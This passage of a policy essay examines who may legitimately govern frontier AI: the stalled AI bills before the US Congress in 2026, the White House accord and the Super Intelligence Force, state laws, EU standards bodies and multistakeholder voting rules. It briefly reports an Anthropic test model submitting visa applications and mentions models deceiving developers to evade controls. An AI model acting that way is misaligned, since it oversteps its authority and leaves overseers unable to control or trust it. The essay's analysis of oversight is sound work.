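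A private body with delegated authority may do what its mandate covers as long as the public authority can still correct it. The mandate doesn't extend to related tasks. If Congress asked a laboratory to test whether models help people make pathogens, the laboratory would have no authority to delay a model over its answers on immigration.

The case for a private body to act is strongest when the legislature is blocked, for example because most members want a rule but the leadership won't schedule a vote, or because a higher level of government forbids a lower one to act. Developers who adopted the tests in a bill with majority support would be doing something the public's representatives had shown they wanted. They would have to use the bill's tests, not a milder set of their own. But almost everyone who loses in politics feels blocked, and vetoes and second chambers are part of how a democracy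 decides. A claim of blockage therefore needs evidence that a majority for the particular rule exists.

Congress in 2026 shows how hard it can be to tell whether legislation is blocked or legislators disagree. By 17 September, none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena (2026), *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*), which looks like a blockage. The experience of the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal also looks like one. They had proposed compulsory government testing before powerful models go on the market (Biometric Update, *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*), and in September 2026 they were still asking congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill (Solender (2026), *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

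But in the same week, Gold and Wu (2026), in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, found no agreement among members on what to do. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described President Trump as still opposed to regulation. Some support for each of eleven bills does not mean that any one of them has a majority. As of early December 2026, Congress had neither adopted nor clearly rejected a general rule for frontier models.

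### The order of 2 June 2026

Trump has gone further than Congress, though only with voluntary measures. Under his order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, officials develop classified tests of how well a model can carry out cyber operations, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom they choose together with the government.

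SOFX's *Trump signs AI order putting NSA at center of pre-release model testing* reports that Trump put off signing an earlier version in May because he feared its 90-day window would hold American companies back against Chinese ones. The final scheme is narrow as well as short, since its threshold depends on cyber ability alone. It wouldn't cover a model that was mediocre at hacking but gave excellent advice on growing pathogens.

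Outsiders have also struggled to find out how the scheme works. On 9 September, 28 groups led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked Trump to publish the framework that officials had drawn up under the order. The groups ranged from the left-leaning Center for American Progress to Americans for Prosperity, which campaigns for smaller government. They accepted that some details might have to stay secret, but argued that a framework known only to the largest developers could entrench those companies and leave Congress legislating without knowing what the government was already doing.

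### Do new models need the government's approval?

One of the bills before Congress would require approval before any advanced model is released. Hashim and colleagues write that it would be "in effect formalizing the Trump administration's current approach".

No US federal licensing rule requires developers to show a frontier model to the government before releasing it. Section 3(c) of the June order rules out any reading that would authorise compulsory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models, and the White House's summary, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, repeats the point.

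It could still be an accurate description of practice. The groups that wrote to Trump thought the early-access process included "the power to deny or restrict access for the general public". Companies also have reasons unrelated to the order to keep the government happy. In September Trump said of the industry, "We're going to watch it closely through the Department of Justice." Developers may well wait for informal approval before they release a model, but the public evidence doesn't establish that they have to, or that officials have ever refused it.

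If informal approval does exist, it does worse on most of the six questions than a licensing law would. Officials would be applying an unpublished standard, and a developer could hardly appeal to a court against a decision that was never officially made. Members of the public who thought a clearance reckless would have even less basis for challenging it.

### The stalled regulator and the White House accord

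The large developers had wanted something more formal. An essay that Demis Hassabis published in July set off talks between Google, OpenAI and Anthropic about a standards body, but the draft executive order for a public-private regulator under federal oversight stalled. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, is the best-known reported opponent of an industry standards body. He advised Trump against one, according to *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026). His advice may have influenced the president heavily or only confirmed what Trump already thought.

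About two weeks after that report, Zuckerberg signed the White House accord. The other signatories were the heads of Google, Anthropic and Nvidia, Elon Musk for SpaceX (which owns the AI developer xAI) and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Microsoft and Amazon aren't among the six. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers of control:

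1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and should stop models from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from everyone else and makes sure that the company acts on them.

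This is a sensible design for a company that wants to catch its own mistakes, but under the accord nobody outside the company has a decision to make. The company hires the outside auditor, and the auditor's reports go to the company's board.

The accord also creates no new regulatory requirements and has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against companies that deceive consumers, might bring a case against a signatory that falsely told the public it was following the accord, but the offence would be the false claim, not the unsafe model.

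With the accord, Trump endorsed promises that the companies could have made without him. This was not delegation, because a public authority can delegate a task only if it has the power to do it or have it done, and no statute gives the president general authority over the safety of frontier models. The endorsement still matters politically, because voters know which elected officials chose this course and can hold them accountable for it. In *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, Robles (2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

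The signatories disagreed about how much the accord had achieved. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks credited the companies with "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

The "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" that commentators began to discuss in October is almost certainly the agreement that the executives signed at the White House in the last week of September, not a second one. The American Bazaar's *Trump creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to coordinate US AI strategy* (2026) uses that title for the September document and describes the same four layers. Londono's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026) also treats it as a voluntary path towards self-regulation, and welcomes it on the whole.

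### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, or SI Force, on 4 October. The name follows his order to federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. His vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff.

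The SI Force is a committee of officials, not a regulator. No statute created it, and it can't fine a developer or stop a release. Its members can compel developers only by using powers they already hold in their own agencies. The adoption of its charter on 15 October started a 120-day period for settling how the government should handle the technology, which ends in mid-February 2027. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the Force asked the president's science advisers for a study of AI risks and that Michael is to build a system through which developers warn the government of breaches and other incidents. The first meeting didn't discuss any new laws or rules.

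Its first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. That week its leaders told the companies that they wouldn't tolerate late notification or a failure to take responsibility, but didn't say what they would do to a company that ignored them.

On 3 December the SI Force met the six signatories and agreed dates for the accord. By 31 December each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, but the companies will only "aim to" have the board committee meet by then (The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*).

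A company can therefore meet the December deadline for the auditor by signing a contract. It will have an auditor a month before it needs any internal standards for the auditor to check, though the auditor can usefully comment on drafts in the meantime. Even if every company has its team, its auditor and a public timetable on 1 January, none needs to have any audit findings by then. Stan notes that the pledges remain voluntary.

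The SI Force may encourage a more ambitious private body. The accord urges its signatories to "meet regularly to establish standards and best practices". In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* (2026), Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the NSA, predicts that Clayton will give the six companies an implicit green light to set up a self-regulatory organisation. Clayton used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises FINRA. Nguyen thinks nobody would trust the six companies if they alone defined safety. He wants public-interest groups and companies that use the models to join as a separate class of members, and to be able to take objections to a government overseer if the organisation ignores them. An implicit green light would fall short of this, because it would let the companies say that Washington approved without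 giving any official a duty to correct them.

### The bills before Congress

The three frontier AI bills before Congress would replace most of this with law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and would let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. The table follows the comparison by Hashim and colleagues.

| | FRONTIER Act | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act |
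|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) | Adam Schiff (Democrat) |
| Who tests models | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Independent verification organisations |
| Condition for release | No binding federal safety standards, though the government can block a model | Models must meet standards set by the government | The government must approve each model |
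| Other features | The least prescriptive of the three | Liability for models' unintended acts, and possible limits on the pace of AI research | A full licensing system |

FRONTIER began as the Great American AI Act, a draft that Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte released on 4 June, with compulsory outside audits and civil penalties (DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026)). The draft would also have overridden many state AI laws. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, thought it was the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier safety, but that this clause made it worse than nothing. Obernolte introduced a shorter version in July, which supporters said would replace a patchwork of state rules with uniform national ones (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)). Trahan's latest revision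 preserves stronger state laws, and Obernolte hasn't formally joined it.

FRONTIER and MONITOR would turn private assessors into delegates of the state, which answers the complaint that nobody authorised them. But Congress may not need them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on a blueprint for federal rules, argues that government testers could be faster and more independent than a private assessment industry built from scratch, because there are only about five frontier laboratories. It adds that a requirement to test before release works only as well as the agency can keep up. The case for private assessors is stronger if Congress is unlikely to fund enough government ones.

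None of these bills will bind anyone soon. They lapse when the present Congress ends in early January, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them in the next one, which Democrats will control. Trump can veto whatever passes. Even if SAFE AI became law, most of it would take effect only after 18 months, though the Commerce Secretary could almost immediately issue emergency orders to halt a model.

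### The law that already exists

California and New York have passed laws that impose binding duties on some American AI developers. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report critical safety incidents to the state. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is similar and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the incidents these state laws cover generally involve actual harm, but also include a model deceiving its developer to get round controls.

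These laws depend mainly on disclosure. A developer has to say how it manages catastrophic risk and can be penalized for not doing what it said, but neither state decides how much risk is acceptable, which leaves that to developers. The federal government has tried to reduce state regulation. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order against what his officials call an inconsistent and costly set of state laws, though such an order can't repeal a state statute. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank study of state and foreign rules, describes active federal opposition to state regulation of frontier AI.

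The European Union has delegated much more than it has left open. Its AI Act, which the elected European Parliament and the member governments adopted in 2024, imposes extra duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models, including risk assessment and the reporting of serious incidents. The Act presumes a model is in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission's power to fine these providers took effect in August 2026. Lawmakers set the duties and left much of the technical detail to European standards bodies and a code of practice. An American industry body that wrote its own rules for models sold in Europe would be competing with rules made under a public mandate.

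In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly set up a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which is due to meet in Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Governments, companies and civil society groups can take part in the dialogue. The panel summarises the evidence without prescribing policy, and military uses are outside its remit. The dialogue gives countries without a frontier developer a hearing, which neither the accord nor any US federal law does. But it can't make rules, so it doesn't supply the consent from democratic governments that Buchanan and Keohane look for.

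### What the public wants

In a Quinnipiac University poll, 91 per cent of Americans thought that the United States should establish safety guardrails for AI, and 74 per cent said they didn't trust the leaders of AI companies (Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026)). That distrust is likely to weaken the perceived legitimacy of any body that those leaders run.

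The result on guardrails is weaker evidence of who people think should write them, because "the United States" could mean Congress, the president or an agency, and a respondent who read the phrase broadly might include a private body approved by the government. Distrust of companies also doesn't imply trust in government. In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,410 American adults in August 2024, 62 per cent had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59 per cent had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use it responsibly.

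Pew's figures are more than two years old, and AI has become a much bigger political issue since. It would be more useful to ask people whether they prefer a federal agency, independent experts, an industry body under public supervision or the companies themselves, and then whether they would accept a decision they disliked. Even if large majorities preferred independent experts, the bodies that AI companies are planning would still have to show they were independent.

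### When companies helped to make the gap

Some of the companies that propose to fill the gap in American AI regulation have worked to keep it open. The clearest allegation concerns Zuckerberg's reported advice to Trump. OpenAI's record is more mixed. It once openly called for the licensing of powerful models, according to CSIS, but in September 2026 it was the strongest supporter of Senate talks that Anthropic, Democrats and AI safety groups feared would let the industry regulate itself (Gold and Wu). AI companies also spend heavily on lobbying and election campaigns.

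Buchanan and Keohane make an allowance for institutions that have no feasible alternative. A company that helped to make the alternative infeasible shouldn't benefit from that allowance, though it can still test its models and bind itself by contract. Similarly, a landlord who talks the council out of hiring a fire inspector should still inspect his own building, because the tenants are better off than if nobody does. But he can't use the lack of a council inspector as a reason for them to accept his verdict, because he caused it.

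Companies have three fair replies to their critics. First, a company may oppose a bill because the bill is bad, as Bullock did when he criticised the Great American AI Act while wanting Congress to legislate. Second, companies act separately, so it would be unfair to hold Meta's lobbying against Anthropic. Third, the companies may have had less influence than their critics assume. Trump has his own reasons for opposing regulation, mainly competition with China, and an elected president who agrees with a lobbyist has still made the decision himself.

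These replies make it hard to assign blame for the past, but a company's future conduct will be easier to judge. The accord acknowledges that it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into laws or regulations. If the new Congress takes up a bill with the same four layers and an agency to enforce them, a signatory that lobbies against those provisions will find it hard to argue that it regulated itself only because Congress wouldn't act.

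## Technical standards bodies

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, marks exams or controls part of a medical device. Many of these duties are broadly worded. For example, a high-risk system must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and its provider must run a quality management system. Two private associations, the European Committee for Standardization (CEN) and its electrical counterpart, CENELEC, are working out what these duties require. Their members are national standards organisations, such as Germany's DIN.

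### One standard from request to legal effect

In October 2025, the quality management standard became the first AI Act standard to go out for public comment. It sets out the written procedures a provider needs for designing, testing and monitoring a high-risk system. It must pass seven steps to gain legal effect.

1. The European Commission, the EU's executive, formally asks CEN and CENELEC for a standard. It made its first AI request in 2023, before the Act had passed, and a revised one in 2025. The national bodies vote on whether to accept.
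2. Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), which the two associations set up in 2021, writes a draft. National bodies appoint the experts. The convenor of the working group responsible for quality management comes from Small Business Standards, which represents small firms. Commission officials attend and advise on the law, but they don't draft or vote.
3. CEN and CENELEC open the draft to public enquiry. Anyone may comment, usually through a national body.
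4. The national bodies hold a weighted vote on the final text. Nobody may change its technical content between this vote and publication.
5. Each national body adopts the text as its own national standard and withdraws any that conflict with it, as Small Business Standards' *How are standards drafted* explains.
6. The Commission checks the standard against its request and the Act.
7. If satisfied, the Commission cites the standard in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette. From then on the law presumes that a company following the standard complies with the duties it covers. Lawyers call this the presumption of conformity.

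A standard can later lose this status. If the European Parliament or a national government objects that the standard does not meet the law's requirements, the Commission decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

The European Commission fully delegates the writing of standards to the standards bodies and can't rewrite a standard it dislikes. In a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, it said it had no power to interfere with technical content that meets the legal requirements. It can write its own "common specifications" if the standards bodies fail, but said it had no plans to do so. Rejecting a standard, which is the Commission's main power, may therefore mean a long wait for another.

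### Counting a vote

CEN and CENELEC aim for unanimity but don't require it. CEN's *Enquiry/Formal Vote* defines consensus as general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important interest. For the formal vote, CEN's rule in the *CEN-CENELEC Internal Regulations* (2026) requires at least 55 per cent of the national bodies voting to be in favour, and the countries in favour must hold at least 65 per cent of the population of all the countries voting. Abstentions don't count. CENELEC's rule requires a simple majority of members and 71 per cent of weighted votes. Each joint standard follows the rule of the association that leads on it.

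When the European Commission has requested a standard, officials count the votes twice, once for all members and once for members from the European Economic Area (EEA), which is the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. If the results differ, the EEA members' vote decides. CEN and CENELEC (2023) introduced this rule after EU lawmakers reserved such decisions for EEA countries.

Suppose twelve countries vote on the quality management standard under CEN's rule. Germany (84 million people) and France (68 million) vote against. Italy (59), Spain (49), Poland (37), the Netherlands (18), Sweden (11), Denmark (6), Finland (6) and Ireland (5) vote in favour, as do two members outside the EEA, Turkey (85) and the United Kingdom (69).

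| Count | Countries in favour | Population in favour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All members | 10 of 12 (83%) | 345 of 497 million (69%) | Passes |
| EEA members only | 8 of 10 (80%) | 191 of 343 million (56%) | Fails on population |

Under CEN's *Voting policy*, the standard would now be "pending". JTC 21 would have two weeks to discuss it and advise CEN's technical board. If the board couldn't agree, its EEA members would decide by weighted vote. The standard would pass if France changed sides, which would raise the EEA population in favour to 76 per cent.

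National standards bodies vote on European standards under the same two thresholds that EU governments use for most of their votes on legislation, 55 per cent of countries and 65 per cent of population. The rule is equally democratic in both cases, but ministers answer to national parliaments, while many national standards bodies are private associations that answer to their members.

### How a voluntary standard acquires legal effect

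European standards are voluntary, even after the Commission has cited them. But if a provider follows the cited quality management standard, its procedures are presumed to comply with the Act, and an inspector who thinks they are inadequate has to rebut that presumption. A provider that writes its own procedures has to show that they meet the Act.

The standards also affect who checks certain biometric systems. A provider that has fully applied the cited standards may assess its own system, while one that hasn't must hire an outside assessor approved by a government. The standards are optional, but most companies will probably follow them because doing so is faster, cheaper and safer.

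Standards from ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) don't have this legal backing. Their joint AI committee has published dozens of standards since 2017. The best known, ISO/IEC 42001, describes how an organisation should manage its AI systems. Companies can ignore it, or they may adopt it and pay for a certificate because customers ask for one. World trade rules encourage governments to base technical regulations on international standards, but each government decides whether to do so.

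The Commission decided that ISO/IEC 42001 could not meet the AI Act's quality management requirement, because the two define risk differently and have different aims. ISO usually defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, whereas the Act focuses on harm to people's health, safety and rights. ISO/IEC 42001 does include an assessment of effects on people, but it starts from the organisation's objectives. JTC 21 had already declined to develop two key standards jointly with ISO and IEC, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024). JTC 21 kept the EU's definition of risk by writing its own texts, but it lost the time it could have saved by adopting finished ones.

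### Two rulings on private standards as public law

The first of the two rulings arose from a dispute over cracked floors in a Dublin youth centre. The builder, James Elliott Construction, blamed Irish Asphalt's crushed stone, and Ireland's Supreme Court asked the EU Court of Justice whether it could interpret the European standard for such stone. The Court ruled in 2016 that it could, because a harmonised standard (one written at the Commission's request to support EU legislation) forms part of EU law once the Commission has cited it, even though a private body wrote it. The Court relied partly on the Commission's control over the process, including its duty to subject the work to "detailed monitoring".

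The ruling made it harder for the Commission to treat citation as a formality. Afterwards it wrote guidance for officials on checking standards and moved the citations into the legislative part of the Official Journal. It has also become more involved in drafting meetings. In February 2025 a dozen officials reviewed every draft AI standard and found problems with the standards' level of detail, structure and scope, and with how they fitted together.

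The second ruling was about public access to standards. Two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission refused because the standards bodies earn money by selling them. In March 2024 the Court overturned the refusal, holding that the public interest in being able to read the law outweighed the standards bodies' commercial interest.

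The Commission interprets this ruling narrowly, arguing that a standard becomes part of EU law only when it is cited and that the public therefore has no similar right to drafts, minutes or lists of participants. The European Ombudsman pointed out in April 2026, in *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that the Court had not ruled on those documents. People can therefore read a finished rule but may never learn who argued for it or what the alternatives were. The public enquiry lets outsiders comment, but by then the committee has usually made the main choices.

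Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman about this secrecy. The Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) reports the decision of 25 November. The Ombudsman found no maladministration and concluded that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them, but urged it to press the standards bodies to be more open. That conclusion largely answers the charge that the Commission approves whatever industry writes, but doesn't settle whether industry has too much influence over the drafts.

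### Who is in the room, and who pays them

National bodies vote on the standards, but experts in the working groups draft them. Corporate Europe Observatory tried to count these experts in January 2025. The European Commission (2025) told the Observatory that data protection and copyright prevented it from publishing the member list and minutes, so the Observatory used its own sample. *Big tech's influence on EU AI standards raises concerns*, a summary of the findings, lists 23 people from academia (16 per cent) and 13 from civil society (9 per cent), which implies a sample of about 143. According to the Observatory, 55 per cent came from companies or consultancies.

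Even an accurate count of this kind has limits. It gives the same weight to someone who attends one meeting and someone who drafts every week. It also doesn't show who a consultant works for, which could be a technology company or a public agency.

JTC 21's inclusiveness task group, which a trade union representative chairs, began its own survey in March 2025. The Commission says the results show that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" make up more than half of the experts. The full results are on a platform closed to the public, and the Commission's summary doesn't give the response rate.

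The two counts may differ mostly because they classify people differently. Corporate Europe Observatory grouped consultants with companies, while some of the same people may have described themselves as independent in the survey. In a sample of 143 with a business share of 55 per cent, reclassifying ten consultants as independent would turn the business majority into a minority. Neither count establishes whether business controls the drafting.

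Publishing each expert's employer and clients would help settle the question. Corporate Europe Observatory asked for rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission replied that such a declaration would exclude AI providers, whose technical knowledge the committee needs. That is a good reason to allow interested experts, but not to keep their interests secret. On disclosure, the Commission said only that someone would have to assess the effect on the standards bodies' business model.

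That business model depends on fees from national members, EU grants and national bodies' sales of standards. As at ISO, the experts' employers normally cover their salaries and travel. Some national bodies also charge for a seat on a committee. An expert who drafts one day a week for three years contributes about 140 working days, which at €500 a day comes to €70,000 before travel. A large company can easily afford that, but a small charity might have to give up hiring someone to pay for it.

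The EU subsidises four organisations to reduce this imbalance. Their average annual grants, which are for all their standards work and not just AI, are €1.65 million for Small Business Standards, €1.37 million for the consumer group ANEC, €833,000 for the environmental coalition ECOS and €366,000 for ETUC. The money has brought real influence in JTC 21, where ANEC has experts in every working group and Small Business Standards leads the group writing some of the main standards. But ECOS seems only to monitor the AI work, and none of the four has a vote. The Commission says EU money covers most of their costs, though its own evaluation still lists the length and expense of the process among their main difficulties.

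### Late standards and a postponed law

By February 2026 the European Commission had not cited any standards for the AI Act. According to its *General FAQ*, it expects CEN and CENELEC to publish the first ones in 2026 and will start its review after that. It therefore seems unlikely to cite any before 2027.

Work on the AI standards was so late by October 2025 that CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted exceptional measures to have the main ones ready by the last quarter of 2026. A small group of experts who were already active would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and the standards would pass through fewer stages. According to the law firm CMS, several committee members warned that this could undermine consensus. The warning has some force, since CEN and CENELEC justify their authority by broad agreement. But a standard is of little use to companies if it arrives after they have to comply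 with the law.

Lawmakers dealt with the problem by postponing the high-risk duties, which had been due to apply from August 2026. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) notes that in June 2026 EU governments gave final approval to new dates of December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

Elected institutions made the decision to postpone an Act of Parliament, which the private committees had no authority to do. But once those institutions had made it easier for companies to prove compliance through standards, the committees' pace affected when the public got the protection it had been promised. Some of the companies with staff on the committees benefit from a later deadline, but that alone isn't evidence that anybody stalled on purpose, which a charge of capture would require. A new subject, dozens of experts and a search for consensus are enough to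 explain a good deal of delay.

In October 2026 the Commission proposed changes to the whole system that would cut the average time for a standard from six years to four. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reports that the proposal would set clearer deadlines for requested standards and clarify when common specifications can be used in their place. It would also let other standards organisations contribute, which may interest the new industry bodies that call themselves standards authorities.

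### The code of practice for general-purpose models

JTC 21's current standards concern high-risk systems, not frontier models. Lawmakers arranged a voluntary code of practice that explains how providers of general-purpose models can meet their separate duties under the Act. In September 2024 the Commission's AI Office appointed independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, as chairs and vice-chairs to write the code. Nearly a thousand companies, academics, civil society groups and others could take part, and the chairs published several drafts before finishing in July 2025. The Commission later endorsed the code.

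The public could therefore find out who was drafting the code and compare successive versions, but it can do neither with JTC 21. The drafting also took less than a year. But the participants had no vote, and model providers had separate workshops with the chairs. A campaign group that lost an argument in JTC 21 could still try to persuade its national body to vote against the draft. If it lost an argument with the chairs, it had to hope that the Commission would overrule them.

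Companies that sign the code can use it to demonstrate compliance, but it doesn't create the presumption of conformity that a cited standard does. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, but both still have to obey the Act.

Although the drafting was under public control, developers, rather than a public body, first decide how much risk is acceptable. The safety and security chapter requires each signatory to set and justify criteria for deciding whether its model's systemic risks are acceptable. The AI Office can challenge a poor justification.

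| | JTC 21 standards | ISO/IEC standards | Code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who authorised it? | EU law and a Commission request | National member bodies | The AI Act, through the AI Office |
| Who pays? | National members, EU grants and experts' employers | National members, sales and experts' employers | The Commission for the process, participants for their own time |
| Who decides? | National bodies, then the Commission | National bodies | Appointed chairs, then the Commission |
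| What is public? | Drafts at the enquiry stage and the final text, with free access on request after citation | Mostly final texts, for sale | Successive drafts and the final text, free |
| Who can overturn it? | The Commission, including after a formal objection by Parliament or a government | ISO and IEC | The Commission |
| What makes it bind? | Presumption of conformity | Contracts, customers or a law that refers to it | Signature, and an easier way to show compliance |

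### Technical expertise and value choices

*Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo, 2025) defends private standards without claiming that they are ideal. It compares them with regulation as it works in practice, not with a perfectly informed and accountable regulator, which doesn't exist. Mueller and Yoo argue that the people closest to the technology write better specifications, can revise them faster and can make them work across borders. Where several standards compete, users can pick the best, as they did when they chose Wi-Fi over Bluetooth for connecting devices to local networks. If a government mandates a poor specification, everyone must use it until officials change it.

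Mueller and Yoo also answer the objection that companies will choose weak standards. They argue that the threat of regulation gives firms a reason to adopt serious ones, that negligence and discrimination law still apply, and that a company that rejected a stricter standard backed by civil society would risk a public backlash. They admit that some standards, such as those against bias, may impose costs on a company without quick commercial benefit.

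Critics object that standards committees make political choices and present them as engineering. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory calls it "deeply problematic" to delegate public policymaking on AI to a private body. Mueller and Yoo reply that people can turn a principle into a specification without ignoring its moral content, and that a well-designed standards process lets people with different interests negotiate what fairness should mean.

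A threshold for bias in software that screens job applications is a fair test of both positions. Suppose the software passes 60 per cent of well-qualified men to a recruiter but only 50 per cent of equally qualified women. With 100 people of each sex in the test, the standard error of the difference is about 7 percentage points, so a 10-point gap could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 of each, the standard error falls to about 2 points, and a gap that size is very unlikely to be due to chance. A standards committee is much better placed than a parliament to set the sample size and testing method.

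Expertise can't settle how large a gap in selection rates a standard for hiring software should allow. Software that selects 50 per cent of well-qualified women and 60 per cent of well-qualified men would pass if a committee adopted the American "four-fifths" rule of thumb, under which one group's selection rate should be at least 80 per cent of the highest group's, because 50 is 83 per cent of 60. The same software would fail if the committee allowed a gap of no more than 5 percentage points. If 10,000 well-qualified women apply, the software rejects 1,000 more of them than it would if it selected them at the men's rate. Statisticians can calculate that number but can't say whether it is tolerable, or how much employers should spend to reduce it.

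Mueller and Yoo's reply would work better for a more open committee than JTC 21, where job applicants have no vote, consumer and trade union representatives can argue but not vote, and the public can't read the minutes. Competition wouldn't help applicants much either, because employers choose and buy the software. CEN and CENELEC also forbid their members to publish rival national standards while a European one is being developed. The backlash that Mueller and Yoo expect depends on people noticing whether a technical document allows a gap of 5 points or 10, which few will do.

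The critics' position also has a weakness, because elected lawmakers didn't choose a number. Under the EU's 2012 standardisation regulation, legislation should define its requirements precisely enough that standards bodies don't misinterpret them, but the AI Act's requirement of "appropriate" accuracy is hardly precise. Parliament would also struggle to set one limit that suited job applications, exams and medical scans, and to keep it up to date. If a committee left the number out and only told each provider to choose a limit and document it, the company would make the value choice instead. Discrimination law would still protect applicants, since following the standard creates a presumption of conformity only with the AI Act, but mostly after the harm had occurred.

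Mueller and Yoo acknowledge that they mostly compare private standards with traditional regulation and leave out mixtures of the two. For the screening software, a mixture looks better than either. JTC 21 could specify the test, and a public authority could set the limit after consulting employers, applicants and equality bodies. The Commission could put the limit in its request to the standards bodies, or in common specifications if those bodies fail to deliver a standard. It would then have to defend the limit before the European Parliament, which can remove the Commission from office.

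## Multistakeholder initiatives

Consumer groups and trade unions can argue in the committee that drafts Europe's AI standards but can't vote. Multistakeholder initiatives offer such groups a share in the decisions, so in principle no company can write the rules alone. In practice, this depends on how the initiative counts votes and what happens to members that break the rules.

### Seats, votes and expulsion

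Most initiatives reserve board seats for each stakeholder group. Some also divide their members into chambers and require a majority in each one to pass a proposal. The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), which certifies timber, has environmental, social and economic chambers, and a motion at its general assembly needs a majority in each.

Suppose the Examiner, the invented body that tests its members' AI models before release, becomes a multistakeholder initiative with 20 voting members, 12 companies and 8 charities. They vote on two proposals. All the companies and one charity support cutting the testing period from 30 days to 10. All the charities and two companies support publishing the full test results.

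| Voting rule | Shorter testing | Full publication |
|---|---|---|
| More than half of all members | Passes with 13 of 20 votes | Fails with 10 of 20 |
| Two-thirds of all members | Fails, one vote short | Fails |
| Each group has half the total weight, and more than half the weight wins | Passes with 56% | Passes with 58% |
| A majority in each chamber | Fails, with 1 of 8 charities in favour | Fails, with 2 of 12 companies in favour |

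Under the first rule, the charities can speak but cannot block a decision. The two-thirds rule lets them block one only until another company joins, because the companies then have the 14 of 21 votes they need. Equal weighting stops companies from winning by recruiting more companies, but they still need the support of only one charity. If a decision requires a separate majority in each group, the companies need the support of five charities.

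Separate majorities are therefore the only rule here that gives the charities a secure veto. The companies get a veto too, so the charities can keep the 30 days but can't get the results published. Mutual vetoes favour whoever likes the existing rules, so it matters who wrote the first version and who decides which organisations belong in the charities' chamber. If the companies could admit seven friendly think tanks to that chamber, they would have 8 of its 15 votes.

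Enforcement usually starts with a complaint. Staff or a panel investigate, and the board can then demand changes, suspend the member or expel it. In 2015 the German branch of the conservation group WWF complained to the FSC that the Austrian timber company Holzindustrie Schweighofer was buying illegally cut Romanian wood. An expert panel recommended cutting ties with the company. The FSC's board first put it on probation, then cut ties in February 2017. Expulsion hurts a timber company because many buyers ask for the FSC label, whereas an AI developer would lose little by leaving a body its customers had never heard of.

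### A review of 40 initiatives

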